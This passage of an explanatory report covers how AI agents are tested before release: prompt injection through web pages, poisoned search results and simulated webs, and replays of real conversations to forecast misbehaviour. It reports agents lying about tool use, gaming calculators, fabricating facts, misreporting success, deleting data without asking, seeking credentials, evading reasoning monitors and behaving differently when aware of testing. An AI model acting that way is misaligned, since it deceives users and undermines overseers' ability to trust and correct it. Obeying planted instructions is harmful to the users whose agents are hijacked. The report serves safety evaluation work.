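*AutoPI* (2026) divides the model's context into the developer's instructions, the user's message and outside data, such as web pages and tool results. The model should obey the first two and treat outside data only as information. But all three reach it as text, and it has to learn from training which parts to obey. An instruction in outside data can look just like one from the user. Anthropic explains that browsing agents are especially exposed because any page, embedded document, advertisement or script can carry such an instruction, and because these agents can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

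In August 2026, a researcher showed that a web page could make a released product, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, run an attacker's code. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this happened in up to 80% of attempts when the researcher asked the assistant to summarise the page. *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Four Signals, 2026) links the demonstration to the model Opus 5. Anthropic replied that the assistant was working as designed. A developer that takes this view may not count such behaviour as a failure in its pre-release tests, however often it occurs.

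In Anthropic's own tests of browsing agents, attacks on Opus 5 had succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. By the rule of three, this supports a success rate below about 2.3% in similar scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results are compatible with the 80% rate in Claude Code, because Claude Code is a coding tool and faced a page that the researcher had designed for it.

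The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. A card for version 5.2, with its own section on injection, followed in November (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Comparing companies is harder still because they don't publish the same tests. A VentureBeat survey of models from spring 2026 found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

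The same model can resist attacks in one setting and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt an attack had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. With safeguards, that figure was still 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others.

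The number of attempts matters because real attackers adapt and keep whichever attack works. If a model resists 990 attacks on a fixed list of 1,000 and always obeys the other ten, the measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those ten can succeed every time. The developer may also have trained the model on attacks similar to those on the list. *AutoPI* notes that adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned the low rates measured on fixed sets.

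Realistic attacks are also hard to write in advance. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) warns that attacks on real websites may differ from the invented ones in a benchmark, so a good score may not mean good performance in real use. Developers can make the test harder with simulated attackers that change their approach after each failure. Anthropic used one to test its Chrome extension, which it had first released as a limited preview. But that attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, so it could still miss a new one.

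Developers can also limit what an agent can do after it reads an outside page. If the Skerra booking tool requires the traveller to approve the ferry, date and price before any payment, then a hidden instruction can't make the agent buy a different ticket without the traveller's approval. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, and a tester can check before release that the tool blocks any payment the traveller hasn't approved.

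## Testing on frozen and simulated copies of the web

To test how an agent reacts to a blocked page or one containing false information, a tester has to control what the agent reads. This is hardly possible on the live web, so researchers save real pages, build working imitations of websites, or have a language model write pages while the agent searches.

### Saved pages

A test on a frozen corpus, meaning a fixed collection of pages, has four steps:

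1. The testers collect pages that together answer each question, along with pages that look relevant but don't help.
2. They build a search index over the collection.
3. They give the agent a search tool and a reading tool that reach only these pages.
4. They compare the agent's answers with reference answers.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) keeps its pages, questions and reference answers fixed, so testers can change one component at a time. Its questions come from BrowseComp, an earlier benchmark that relied on live search. *CORE* (2026) reports that BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. When the BrowseComp-Plus researchers changed only the search engine, a better one led to more accurate answers with fewer searches.

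The reference answers can go out of date, though. A test saved on the Monday before the Skerra ferry's ban would mark a system wrong for knowing about the ban.

Testers can also add bad pages to a recording. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, recorded Google results for 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top results with pages that promoted a particular brand, and tested 13 models on six versions of this attack. The share of attacks that led the model to recommend the brand ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

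Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 2.3% of cases when text hidden in a page gave the model an order, and in 18.2% when text hidden in the same way read like evidence. A test that contained only orders would have made the model look much safer than it was.

The agent's first search always returned the planted pages, so these figures apply to cases where the attacker's pages already rank among the top results. Chen and colleagues present them as estimates for a controlled environment, not as predictions of attack rates on the live web.

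Saved pages can also be fictional, which stops a model from answering from memory. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 write 15,476 articles across 77 invented websites. They dropped any question that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. When they put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true articles were still in the index, and the model could search as often as it needed, but it made hardly any more tool calls (6.6 per question, up from 6.5). People using the same tools scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although the sample was small. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

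### Working copies of websites

A saved web page can't process a booking, so testers use an imitation website with its own database to test agents that take actions. As the agent logs in, clicks and fills in forms, the site updates its records. The testers check those records after the run, then reset the database for the next one. Every run starts with the same code and records, but the pages the agent sees depend on what it does.

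WASP, a 2025 security benchmark for web agents, plants instructions on such sites. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases.

Newer projects aim for many more sites. For *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 244 imitation websites with 12,984 tasks, starting from real web addresses. One program explores the real site and builds the copy, and a second checks the copy and directs repairs. *WebHarbor* (2026) documents two problems with the live web that motivate this work: bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one well-known benchmark, and changes to websites had made 22% of the tasks in another out of date.

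Each way of copying a website has limitations. Xie and colleagues point out that hand-built copies require new engineering for every site, that recordings can respond only to actions someone captured, and that a site written by a model can differ from the real one. *Weblica* (2026) adds that recording works only for sites that yield stable recordings, which probably leaves out many of the fast-changing sites where live information matters most. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes generated sites where every page looks plausible but the task as a whole is impossible. For example, an imitation of the Skerra booking site might offer a bicycle space but never save the booking, so the agent would fail because of a fault in the copy.

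### Pages written during the test

Instead of preparing pages in advance, testers can have a model write them in response to each search. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, did this as follows:

1. The tester sets three probabilities: that a page looks trustworthy, that it is relevant, and that its facts are correct.
2. The agent sends a search query.
3. The software intercepts the query and draws the three properties at random, using those probabilities.
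4. A language model writes one page with these properties, and the agent receives it as the search result.

The questions, the probabilities and the page-writing model stay fixed. But two agents that search differently will read different pages, so their runs can be compared on average, not page by page.

The researchers ran 12 systems, mostly small ones, through 33,600 trials. Several agents built on openly available models answered confidently from pages with obvious signs of unreliability. On the easier question set, the systems often gave the right answer from memory when every page was wrong. A tester who counted only correct answers might have mistaken recall for careful reading.

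Rousseau and colleagues also had to decide what an agent should do when its evidence is bad. If T, R and F are the shares of trustworthy, relevant and factual pages, the reliability of the evidence is

ρ = T · R · F

A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and declining to answer scores 1 − ρ. If all pages are relevant and look trustworthy but half are false, ρ is 0.5, so an agent that declines gets half a point.

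Generated pages don't always match their labels. When three people checked 50 of them, their judgments matched the intended labels 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factual accuracy. A condition labelled "100% false" may therefore contain some pages that a reader would judge correct.

| Design | Fixed between runs | What testers can vary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved pages | Pages, search index, reference answers | Added pages and their rank | Nothing changes after the save |
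| Imitation websites | Site code and starting records | Page content, records, planted instructions | The copy may behave unlike the real site |
| Pages written on demand | Questions, page-writing model, share of each kind of page | Almost any property of a page | The model makes mistakes of its own |

### What testers gain and lose on the live web

A snapshot lets a developer compare this month's model with last month's on identical pages, but it removes the new rules, blocked pages and shifting search results that cause many of the failures that depend on live information. Testing on the live web keeps these, though the next team to run the test will get different pages. In the UniACE comparison, agents also always scored higher on saved pages than on live ones.

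In live tests, the agent may also find the test itself. People copy published benchmark questions onto revision sites, forums and data repositories, often with the answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research. On the set taken from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% of the time one step later.

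The effect on the final score was smaller, because the agent could have answered many of these questions anyway. Leaving out the 507 questions lowers its accuracy on that exam from about 87% to 85%. Wang and colleagues report the largest inflation, about four percentage points, on 149 questions from a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the overall score of 24.8% and the 20.8% on questions for which no benchmark-related link appeared in the search results. But the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can explain about two points at most. The rest may be because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty.

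Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much. But they made the test nearly useless for measuring how well Gemini researches a medical question.

Blocking revision sites helps only with some benchmarks. Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, retrieved none of the licensing exam answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend private questions, full records of what the agent read, and isolated test environments, which again means testing without the live web.

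### Training an agent in a simulated web

Hashmi and colleagues used a generated web for training as well as testing. Their agent is a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that fills in web forms. A second model, WebWorld-14B, predicts the page that would follow each click or entry. A third model judges whether the agent has completed its task.

The first stage of training improves the agent's basic skill. Another model invents tasks and earns the largest reward for tasks that the agent completes about half the time. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, the reward before a deduction for repetitive tasks is

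q(p) = 1 − 2·|p − ½|

A task that the agent always or never completes earns nothing. As the agent improves, the task writer has to find harder tasks.

The second stage adds an attacker, a model that can plant one instruction during each run. The researchers save runs in which the agent succeeded, replay each one up to the step the attacker chooses, and insert the instruction. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent now fails, so it gets no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway. The agent then trains on the new attacks, on earlier attacks and on clean tasks, and the attacker adapts to the improved agent in the next round.

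After three rounds of each stage, the agent completed more of the 150 test tasks in the simulated web:

| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Attackers from the training process | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3, a frontier model not used in training | 23.0% | 30.7% |

The gain of 7.7 points against Kimi K3, about a third of the original rate, matters most because the agent had never trained against it. But when Kimi K3 was the attacker, a single planted instruction still lowered the trained agent's performance by about 51 points.

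The researchers also ran the agent in a real browser, but only after the first stage and without attacks. Its success rate, measured by a strict check of the submitted form, rose from 25.6% to 44.4%, so the skill it gained in simulation carried over. But in the simulated web, the judge had put the same agent's success rate at 79.3%. Nobody has tested the second stage's gain against attacks outside the simulated web.

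Mistakes by the simulator and the judge help explain the gap. WebWorld-14B sometimes displayed a value that the agent had never entered, and it accepted badly formed commands that the browser rejected. In the first round, five of the task writer's 150 pages gave two elements the same identifier. The judge accepted two runs that submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct total was 21,042. For tasks that involved finding the cheapest option that met several conditions, the judge accepted 40% to 58% of runs in the simulated web, while none passed the strict check in the browser.

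The simulator may also have overstated the effect of some attacks. In 13.4% of the cases where an attack turned success into failure, the agent took the same actions with and without the attack, and only its final message differed. In one such case, the simulated page displayed a notice that it had blocked the form, and the agent reported this to the user.

Hashmi and colleagues write that "None of these results certify robustness against arbitrary page authors", and they say the results don't certify it for real browsers, screenshots or unfamiliar websites either. Their work is good evidence that practice against an adaptive attacker helps, but the figures of 57.5% and 30.7% are not estimates of how the agent would do on real pages.

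### Plotting failures against the number of bad pages

Most of these experiments compare a clean web with one level of contamination, but the level varies in real searches. The Skerra hire shop published a single false page, while a claim that has spread through a feedback loop may fill most of the results. Testers could cover this range by varying the proportion of false results and recording the effect at each level, as toxicologists do with doses of a substance in a dose-response test.

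The test would start with 400 ordinary questions and ten saved search results for each. The testers would replace 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the ten results with pages from different sites that support the same false answer, placing them at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the list. That makes 13 conditions and 5,200 runs per system. A run would count as a failure if the system stated the false answer as true, but not if it declined to answer.

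Two published experiments give examples of such curves. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents up to five false documents on each of 100 tasks. No report adopted the false conclusion when there were no false documents, but 54.7% did with one, and adding more raised the rate only to between 58% and 61%. The rate for Gemini Deep Research rose more gradually, from 27% with one document to 54% with three. Chen and colleagues found a steeper rise for Gemini 3 Flash, from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source had almost no effect, so a tester should count distinct sources rather than copies.

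Neither experiment found that rank mattered much. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the false documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. This casts some doubt on Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that models trusted the false article because it was at the top. They did not test this by moving the article lower. Timing mattered far more than rank. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Tests of agents that search many times should therefore also vary when the false documents arrive.

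The failure rates below are invented, for two imaginary systems. They assume that rank makes no difference.

| False pages among ten results | System A fails | System B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 24% | 10% |
| 4 | 26% | 45% |
| 8 | 30% | 80% |

System A often believes a lone false page. System B usually disregards one, but gives way when many of the results agree. To turn a curve into an overall failure rate, let c(k) be the failure rate with k false pages and w_k the share of requests that meet k false pages. Then

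F = Σ_k w_k · c(k)

Suppose 5% of requests turn up false pages. If these are scattered errors, with 4% of all requests turning up one and 1% turning up two, System A fails on 2.9% of requests and System B on 2.2%. If they come from a campaign, with 1% of all requests turning up two, 2% turning up four and 2% turning up eight, System A fails on 3.3% and System B on 4.5%. The developer can't tell which system is safer without knowing what people will publish.

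The curve does support a ceiling. If a share e of requests meets false pages like those in the test, at the doses tested, then

F ≤ (1 − e) · c(0) + e · max c(k)

With e at 5%, the ceiling is 3.4% for System A and 5.9% for System B, regardless of how the false pages are distributed. The developer can also see that System A needs to learn to look for a second source, and that System B needs to check whether sources that agree are independent. Once the product is in use, the developer can measure w_k and get a new estimate from the same curve without another test.

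With 400 questions, a measured rate of 20% is uncertain by about four points either way. System A's rise from 20% to 24% could therefore be due to chance, but the jump in System B's rate between two and four pages is too large for that.

### Failures that nobody thought to simulate

A simulated web contains only the kinds of bad content that its designers put there. The dose-response test above uses false pages, but true pages can also mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes an attack that seeds search results with correct answers to slightly different questions. An agent asked about electric bicycles on the Skerra ferry might find an accurate page about electric scooters and apply the scooter rule to the bicycle. A designer who thinks of bad content as false content would leave such pages out, and an agent that passed the test could then fail on a web with no false pages.

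Automated search is the best answer to this objection, because a program can write thousands of bad pages and keep the ones that work, including wordings and combinations that no designer would have written down. SafeSearch already used a language model to write its test pages. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) extends this to several rounds. In each round, a model picks a strategy from a pool and writes a fake document for the question. The document is then ranked with the real results, so its position depends on how well it matches the agent's query.

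Hashmi and colleagues' results suggest that such a search can still miss much stronger attacks. Attackers that had been trained against their agent cut the untrained agent's completion rate from 74.9% to 48.1%, but Kimi K3 cut it to 23.0% without that training. Some of this difference may come from the simulator, which put the exact text that Kimi K3 requested to mark its attack on the page in at least 72% of runs, but included the trained attackers' text in fewer than 1%.

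An automated search can also vary only what the simulator allows it to change. The attacker in AdvSim2Real can add a notice to a page, but it can't block the agent from the page, return last year's search snippet, or change the meaning of a field from bicycle spaces to car spaces. The search can't find failures caused by such changes unless a designer first adds the changes to the simulator. Automated search is therefore much better at finding new examples of a known kind of failure than at finding new kinds.

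An unsuccessful search also does not put an upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three applies to trials drawn at random from the conditions of interest, but an attacking program chooses its own trials. If 3,000 attacks fail, the developer has learned only that this program did not find a successful attack with this simulator and budget.

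## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Besides frozen and simulated webs, a company that already runs a chatbot can use people's past conversations with it as test material. In a deployment simulation, the developer replays these conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. OpenAI published a large trial of the method in June 2026, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the trial in detail.

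### The five steps

Suppose model Y is in use and the developer wants to know how a new model, X, would behave in its place.

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and deletes the rest. The part it keeps is the prefix.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
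3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for a grader (another language model), and counts how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the developer releases X, it runs the same graders on real conversations with X and reports how far off the forecast was.

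Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X answers conversation prefixes from model Y's users. For a category of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the forecast rate and r_c(X) is the rate after release.

A user might have asked GPT-5.2 in January when the Skerra ferry sails, got an answer, and then asked about electric bicycles. In the simulation GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2, the newer model receives this exchange, including the older model's answer about sailing times, and writes its own reply about bicycles. The simulation stops after that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

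The main advantage of replaying real conversations is that testers don't have to guess what users will ask. The sample contains school essays, half-finished thoughts and questions about ferries in roughly the proportions that people send them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents and all conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about errors that come from users' documents.

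The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. None covers mistakenly repeating false information from a web page. A reply that wrongly allowed electric bicycles on the Skerra ferry, based on an outdated page from the operator, would pass all 20 graders. A developer could add a category for such errors, but the grader would need access to the ferry's current rule.

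The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. It improved the simulation after the model's release and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine categories of harmful content. When a category's rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. The models produced none in response to these prompts, so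 the test could not show a change, but the rate in real use changed each time.

A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, the simulation had a smaller advantage, with 20 right compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts. The simulation also estimates the rate itself, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

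It was harder to beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each predicted rate p against the K cases of misbehaviour found among N replies:

loss = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means the prediction made the observed count more probable. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly higher average loss, so the test gave no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66). The team had initially miscopied one of GPT-5.2's rates, which favoured the simulation, and p was 0.20 before they corrected it.

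A few categories largely determined this result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies. In the last column, a positive number means the simulation did worse than assuming no change.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Difference in loss (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +10.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +5.7 |
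| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −9.7 |

The differences for all 20 categories add up to +6.5. The simulation would have beaten the simple assumption if the fabricated facts category were excluded, and it would have done far worse if the category for lying about tools were excluded. One release with 20 categories is too little evidence to settle whether the method beats the simple assumption on average.

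The simulation did better where behaviour changed more. It came closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release, even though nobody had thought to test for it. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

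The same fault produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of only about three.

Users' conversations might have changed between the two releases, or the simulated environment might have differed from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own users. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

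r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] · [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the prefix error, which comes from using an earlier model's conversations. The second is the environment error, which remains even with the right model and conversations. The two errors can partly cancel.

In the worst forecasts, the environment was by far the larger source of error. With a perfect environment, no category would have been off by more than about 2.5 times, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from what ChatGPT's users get, which they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, and this can be checked over the next few releases.

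The split does not show how much of the error came from changes in the web. A change in what people ask, Q_t, appears as prefix error. A change in what a search returns, R_t, appears as environment error, along with every engineering fault. If GPT-5.4 answers a March question again in April and its search finds April's pages, the prefix is the same but the documents differ, and fixing the software would not remove the resulting error.

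The small prefix error was also measured across a gap of only about six weeks, between the end of the GPT-5.2 conversations on 31 January 2026 and the start of the GPT-5.4 conversations on 12 March. People's questions may not have changed much in that time, but they could change a great deal in a week with an election or a war.

Weekly misbehaviour rates from each of the earlier deployments also suggest that conditions matter even when the model stays the same. For the median category, rates varied more within a deployment than between one deployment and the next. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

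Such variation within a deployment could come from changes in questions and web pages, or from OpenAI updating the model's standing instructions and other settings while people are using it. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, Williams and colleagues conclude that a developer should probably take prefixes from the most recent weeks. They used a longer period for the forecasts in this trial.

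### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files, services and web pages outside the conversation. The developer often can't restore all of these to their earlier state, and can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it might delete data or leak secrets. OpenAI names web search among the tools that are difficult to imitate, because search results change constantly.

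Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model as a tool simulator. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. It had four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce a temporary outage, which matters because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.
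- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the files, as long as they don't need a network or other outside systems.
- **A database of past tool calls.** Examples from other conversations show what a given tool's responses usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also built on GPT-5.4, the real continuation of a task and a simulated one in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

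In a second check, more directly relevant to forecasting, GPT-5.4 redid its own past tasks with simulated tools, and its misalignment rates were close to those in the real record.

OpenAI has since used the method on a stronger model, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated continuation in 42.6% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. Comparing the two models is probably more reliable than looking at either rate alone, because many faults in the simulator will affect both.

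### Realistic responses can still be out of date

A simulator that perfectly reproduces past tool responses can still be wrong about what a model will encounter after release. Suppose an agent looked up the Skerra ferry's rules on Monday, when electric bicycles were allowed, and the ferry bans them before a new model goes into use on Thursday. When the developer replays the task to test the new model, the simulator returns Monday's page. The judge can't distinguish this response from the real one because they are identical, but the new model's users will be subject to the ban.

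Three of the simulator's four aids are records of earlier work. The fourth, access to network services, can bring in newer information, but only up to the day of the test.

The judge's comparison is also a poor detector of rare content. Suppose that one real continuation in 1,000 includes a web page with a planted instruction, and that the simulator never writes such a page but is otherwise perfect. Even an ideal judge could recognise the real continuation only in that one case and would have to guess in the other 999. The simulated continuation would therefore win

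0.999 × 0.5 = 49.95%

of the comparisons. The realism score would be almost perfect, yet the simulation would forecast no failures from planted instructions at all.

A developer could make better use of the same replay setup by deliberately changing some tool responses, keeping the real conversation prefixes but putting a lapsed rule, a false page or a hidden instruction into the search results. This would measure how often the model fails when it is given such material, using questions people really ask instead of ones a tester invented.

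### Whether the model recognises a replay

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Replayed chats give it few clues that it is being tested, since real people wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, replayed conversations and a range of traditional tests. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation looked like a test, and monitors read GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or overseen.

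| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The middle row uses only tests of alignment, because the monitor found no such reasoning in tests of ability.

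Newer models and simulated tools have weakened this advantage. In the replay of coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

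The trend has continued. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, which makes a count based on that reasoning less dependable.

Anthropic looks for awareness of testing inside the model as well as in its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged this awareness to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These percentages come from Anthropic's own audits, not replays of users' conversations, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's.

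Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the test was measuring changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A clumsy search result in a replay may therefore matter mainly because it gives the model an idea, right or wrong, of what the tester wants to see.

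### Replays by outside evaluators

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations, so an outside evaluator needs a substitute. One is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

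The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful to an evaluator with no other evidence, but it is a weak basis for approving a release.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat prompts triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use, so old conversations can expose a fault that did not exist when people wrote them. But errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to agents, including lying about tools and calculator hacking itself. WildChat is therefore least reliable for behaviour that involves tools, and live information also enters through tools.

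Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

The age of the conversations is a bigger problem for questions about current facts. Someone who asked in May 2023 about ferries "this summer" wanted the 2023 timetable, so a model that answers now, using today's search results, faces a different task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they are unlike most of the long tasks that people now give to agents.

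SWE-chat is a newer public dataset of real coding sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from her own organisation, Transluce. She found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions, and of agents evading monitors in about another 2%. She did not replay the sessions with a new model, but an evaluator could use such sessions as prefixes. Only a developer could then check the resulting forecasts against private data, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

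### What old conversations leave out

A stored conversation can't contain pages published after it took place, such as the Skerra hire shop's false page, or questions prompted by later events, such as the attack in Sutherland Springs.

New connectors, which let a model read or act in another service, create a similar gap. If a release lets ChatGPT read a user's email for the first time, the old conversations contain no requests that use this access, and the simulator's database contains no responses from the email service. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

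People also react to the new model itself. They try to provoke it, give it longer tasks if it seems more capable, and publish its strange replies, as Marvin von Hagen did with Bing's. Because the simulation stops after a single turn, it can't show how a user would respond to the new model's answer.

OpenAI paused the internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, then built new tests from the failures it had observed. It now advises testing agents on tasks as long as those they perform in real use. Replaying the last turn of an old task does this only if the new model's tasks are about as long as the old model's.

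Very rare failures are out of reach for a different reason. OpenAI states that its trial could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it:

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but it could not rule out rare ones. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at about 0.4 per 100,000. The researchers' limit was higher, about 2.9 per 100,000, because they assumed only that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. At that rate, a billion replies could include some 29,000 cases.

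Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky kinds of conversation more often and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a search about a small local business. The developer could replay 100,000 of these and multiply their failure rate by 0.01 to get their contribution to the overall failure rate. This would give a far better estimate with the same amount of computing.

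## Releasing in stages

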